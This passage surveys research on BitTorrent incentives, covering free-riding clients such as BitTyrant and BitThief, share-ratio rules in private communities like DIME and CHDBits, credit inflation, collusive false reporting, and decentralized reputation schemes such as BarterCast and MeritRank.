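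Piatek and colleagues built BitTyrant, a program that estimates how much it would receive from each possible partner and how much it would have to send in return. It serves the partners that would return the most per unit sent first, and continues down the list until its upload capacity runs out. It gives 10% less to a partner that keeps sending for three rounds and offers 20% more to one that stops.

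In a test on 114 real swarms, BitTyrant ran alongside a standard program with the same upload limit. It was 1.72 times as fast in the median swarm and at least twice as fast in a quarter of the swarms.

Downloads became faster on average when all 350 computers in a test swarm used BitTyrant but still gave away their spare capacity. But when fast members kept that capacity for themselves, a slow member's average download time rose from 314 seconds to 733. Fast members had been giving the others more than tit for tat required. Piatek and colleagues conclude that BitTorrent worked well because most people used the software unmodified.

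Other programs uploaded nothing and downloaded only from seeders and through the random slots. The program in Sirivianos, Park and colleagues' *Free-riding in BitTorrent Networks with the Large View Exploit* requests more members from the tracker every 15 seconds, as if it had just joined, and connects to everyone it finds. If each member gives one random slot to one of 50 candidates, a program with 50 connections can expect to have one slot at any time, and a program with 250 can expect five.

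This free rider beat an ordinary program in 12 of 15 public swarms, although the researchers ran each comparison only once. The three failures were in swarms of fewer than 75 members, where it couldn't find many more partners than usual. Sirivianos and colleagues also set up their own swarms of about 300 downloaders, all with equally fast connections. The table shows the average time to download a small file, in seconds.

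| Share of free riders | Free riders | Members who upload |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 741 |
| 10% | 823 | 872 |
| 40% | 1,299 | 1,290 |
| 60% | 1,720 | 1,581 |

Tit for tat eventually benefits members who upload, because they find one another and trade. But even when 60% of members were free riders, uploading nothing lengthened a download by only 9%, and everyone took more than twice as long as in a swarm without free riders. The test somewhat favoured free riders, because members who uploaded stayed online as seeders after they finished downloading.

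Sirivianos and colleagues then tested whitewashing, in which free riders disconnected from each partner after receiving data and reconnected as strangers. With 10% free riders, the free riders' average time rose from 823 seconds to 852, probably because they took up random slots that honest members needed to find each other, which slowed the whole swarm.

This kind of free riding can work without seeders. *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap* (Locher et al.) presents BitThief, a program that contributes no real data and still achieves high download rates in swarms without them.

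These attacks didn't ruin BitTorrent. By late 2009, average download speeds in two large public communities were about four times those measured in 2003 and 2004. Faster home connections probably explain much of the rise. Even so, if most members had switched to programs like BitThief, there would have been little to download.

### Minimum ratios

Private communities give members a reason to keep uploading after a download finishes. Members join, often by invitation only, and the community records each account's total uploads and downloads across all files. The share ratio is uploads divided by downloads. A member whose ratio falls below the minimum gets a warning and may then lose the right to download, or lose the account. Unlike tit for tat, this score lets a member upload to one stranger today and download from another next month.

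In *Public and private BitTorrent communities*, Meulpolder, D'Acunto and colleagues (2010) measured over 500,000 computers in two public communities and three private ones (the last three in the table).

| Community | Overall rule | Median download speed (kilobits per second) | Seeders per downloader | Median time as a seeder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay | None | 333 | 2.6 | 1.8 hours |
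| EZTV | None | 294 | 6.6 | 4.7 hours |
| TVTorrents | Credits, no debt | 1,362 | 104.5 | 17.9 hours |
| TorrentLeech | Ratio of 0.4 | 1,030 | 25.4 | 16.8 hours |
| PolishTracker | Ratio of 0.55 | 1,331 | 63.8 | 20.2 hours |

Members of the private communities downloaded three to five times as fast and stayed online much longer. The rules don't explain all of this difference, because communities that admit people by invitation probably attract keener members with better connections, and fewer of their members were behind firewalls that block incoming requests. Members stayed online for similar lengths of time in all three private communities, although the rules differed. Meulpolder and colleagues infer that having a rule matters more than its details, but the similarity could also mean that the kind of member matters more than the rule.

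Tit for tat hardly mattered in the private communities. In TVTorrents, nearly all data came from seeders once a file was about two hours old. Seeders don't ask for anything in return, so BitTyrant's way of exploiting tit for tat is little use against them, and a cheat has to manipulate the record of uploads and downloads instead.

### A currency that grows with every download

DIME, a community for sharing recordings of live concerts, set its minimum ratio at 0.25. Ian Kash, who co-wrote the models of credit supply and crashes, studied it with a different team. Kash, Lai and colleagues (2011), in *Economics of BitTorrent Communities*, express the rule as a balance:

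credit = 4 × uploads − downloads.

Newcomers start at zero and can go up to 5 gigabytes into debt. Each gigabyte transferred subtracts 1 credit from the receiver's balance and adds 4 to the sender's, so the total in the system grows by 3 credits.

In the earlier models, a supply that kept growing like this would end in a crash, but DIME was still running after seven years. In a snapshot of nearly 110,000 accounts, half had a ratio of at least 0.5, twice the minimum, and 30% had at least 1. Accounts also clustered at the minimum of 0.25, which looks like a threshold strategy.

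The other members had reasons to upload besides credits. DIME gave badges and extra privileges to members with high ratios, and leaving a computer on is much less trouble than babysitting. In the models, members serve only to earn credits, so DIME doesn't contradict them, but it suggests that a plentiful supply of credits is less dangerous when serving takes little effort and earns respect.

DIME's moderators chose 0.25 after polling members, and had ruled out a ratio of 1 in advance with good reason. If one member shares a 10-gigabyte file and ten others download it, those ten receive 100 gigabytes in total. The original uploader has to supply at least 10 of these, so the downloaders can upload at most 90 between them, an average ratio of 0.9. If two of them have fast connections and together upload 50 gigabytes, the other eight can upload an average of only 5 gigabytes each, a ratio of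 0.5. They would meet DIME's requirement but fall short in a community that required 0.7, however willing they were to upload.

### Willing uploaders with nobody to serve

CHDBits, a community for high-definition video, required 0.7. When Jia, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *User behaviors in private BitTorrent communities*, examined its 33,041 active swarms, 79.9% had seeders but no downloaders. The median member had spent 70 days downloading and 1,100 days as a seeder. (These totals count each file separately, so offering ten files for a day adds ten days.)

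Seeding for longer did little to raise a member's total uploads. Connection speed and timing mattered more. Jia and colleagues tracked 3,776 participants sharing one 11.6-gigabyte file and found that those who became seeders early generally uploaded more. Most of the demand came in the first few hours, and latecomers had to compete with hundreds of other seeders. Overall, 60% of participants uploaded less than 10 gigabytes, and 5% uploaded more than 50.

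Jia and colleagues divide members into "dedicators", who spend at least as long seeding as downloading, and "gamers", who don't. The gamers had lower ratios but still mostly met the minimum, and they could upload about ten times as fast as the dedicators. The label "gamers" seems unfair, because a member who uploads quickly when people want a file may help more than one who offers it for a month after everyone has it.

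Idle seeders are still useful because they keep old files available for anyone who wants one later, but the ratio rule gives them no credit for this. On DIME, every gigabyte downloaded used the same amount of credit, but a new file gave a member far more chance to earn it back. Members downloaded new and old files equally often, although there were about 25 times as many old ones.

A natural experiment suggests that users downloaded few older files partly because downloads used up credits. For a few days over Christmas 2010, downloads on DIME were free, while uploads still earned credits. Kash and colleagues found that downloads of files more than a week old rose by 60% to 70%, and downloads of files more than 60 days old nearly doubled. Downloads of new files hardly changed, so the increase was probably not due to people having more spare time over the holiday. The number of seeders barely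 rose, so the existing ones must have had spare capacity.

Newcomers were most likely to choose files badly. The median member who had joined within the past two weeks started a download four days after the file appeared, compared with 11 hours for those who had been members for more than 50 days. Some newcomers may have joined for one old recording and never meant to upload. Others probably didn't realise that downloading an old file could leave them in debt with no way out. Kash and colleagues suggest keeping newcomers away from old files at first, or at least warning them, but a ban could put off people who joined to find those files.

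### Rewards for time, and lower prices

A community can help members who can't find anyone to upload to by counting time as well as data. TorrentLeech required members to upload 40% of each file or stay online with it for 24 hours. PolishTracker required uploading a full copy or staying online for 48 hours. But both also had an overall minimum ratio, so members who met the time requirement might still lose their accounts.

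If a network rewards members for time spent seeding, a member could collect the reward by leaving a program running with its upload speed limited to almost nothing. In *Interview with DIME moderators, conducted over email in January 2011*, the moderators rule out any reward for seeders who aren't uploading. Idle seeders' programs had also overloaded DIME's trackers by continuing to report to them.

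Free days help members who are struggling to maintain their ratios, because downloads on those days don't count against them. The extra demand also gives seeders more chances to upload. But if free days are too frequent or predictable, members will wait for them to download.

Jia and colleagues prefer to charge fewer credits for a download as the number of seeders per downloader rises. Old files would then require few credits while many people were offering them, and more when seeders became scarce. TVTorrents already adjusted the reward for uploading, giving 1.5 credits per byte instead of 1 in swarms with too few seeders. Kash and colleagues warn that lowering the charge for downloads too far could cause a crash. Jia, Rahman and colleagues show that private communities can stop functioning when there is too little credit or too much, and they design a system that automatically adjusts the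 rules to prevent both problems.

### Can members buy their way out?

DIME accepted donations, which could help pay for the site, but refused to turn them into credits. One moderator called doing so "selling downloads". Donors got more time before DIME enforced the ratio, but donating did not reduce how much they eventually had to upload. About 7% of members had donated.

DIME deliberately never let users sell credits, so its records can't show whether selling them would have reduced uploads. By contrast, the company behind BitTorrent introduced a tradable token, BTT, in 2019, which downloaders could offer in exchange for faster service. There appears to be no published comparison of how much people uploaded with and without the token. A useful comparison would have to separate people who uploaded to earn tokens from those who would have uploaded anyway.

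### False reports

DIME's server relied on each member's program to report what it had sent and received, because the server didn't observe the transfers itself. Someone could alter the program to exaggerate. A server can catch crude lies by comparing totals, since the uploads that members of a swarm report shouldn't exceed the downloads they report, but two members who lie together can make the totals match.

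DIME's low ratio would have made false reports especially profitable. If two members each claimed to have sent the other a gigabyte, each would gain 4 credits and lose 1. They would gain nothing if credits passed from receiver to giver. A cheat could also open a spare account, report that it had downloaded 5 gigabytes from the main account, and abandon the spare in debt. The main account would gain 20 credits, enough to download 20 gigabytes.

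DIME limited the number of accounts and banned people who opened one after another to avoid uploading. These rules make cheating harder but don't verify any transfer. Kash and colleagues cite research on HDChina, another private community, that describes collusion as an inherent problem and proposes a statistical way to detect it. None of these studies measured how many members lied about their uploads, so the upload totals in private communities may be somewhat inflated.

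### Keeping score without a central record

A central record also gives a community a single point of failure. In 2005, DIME's predecessor was shut down by its internet provider over a copyright claim. Some designers have therefore tried to spread the record among members.

KARMA, a design that researchers at Cornell University published in 2003, stores each member's balance on a group of other members' computers. (It is not the karma mechanism used for fast lanes.) A transfer counts only if most of the group agree on it. Newcomers must solve a time-consuming puzzle to open an account, and the system periodically adjusts all balances to keep the average steady. But someone with enough fake accounts could control most of the computers that store a balance and rewrite it, so the balances are secure only if accounts are hard to open.

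Ganga's *Sharing Incentives for Lazy Free-Riders in BitTorrent and the BarterCast Reputation System* (2010) examines BarterCast, which is part of Tribler, a file-sharing program from Delft University of Technology. Each member's program keeps its own record of the member's exchanges instead of relying on an agreed ledger. It also receives reports about other members' exchanges. Because these may be false, it limits the credit given through any reporter to the amount that reporter has uploaded to the member. Suppose the Coles have uploaded 10 gigabytes to the Archers and report receiving 500 gigabytes from the Dunns. The Archers' program then credits the Dunns with at most 10 gigabytes through the Coles.

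A ring of fake accounts that vouch only for one another gains nothing. But the Coles could vouch for a hundred fake accounts, and each might get credit for up to 10 gigabytes based on the same upload.

*MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) is designed to limit how much fake accounts gain rather than prevent it entirely. Credit shrinks each time it passes through another member, and shrinks further if all of it comes through a single go-between, as it would for the Coles' fake accounts. An honest newcomer who has dealt with only one member loses credit in the same way.
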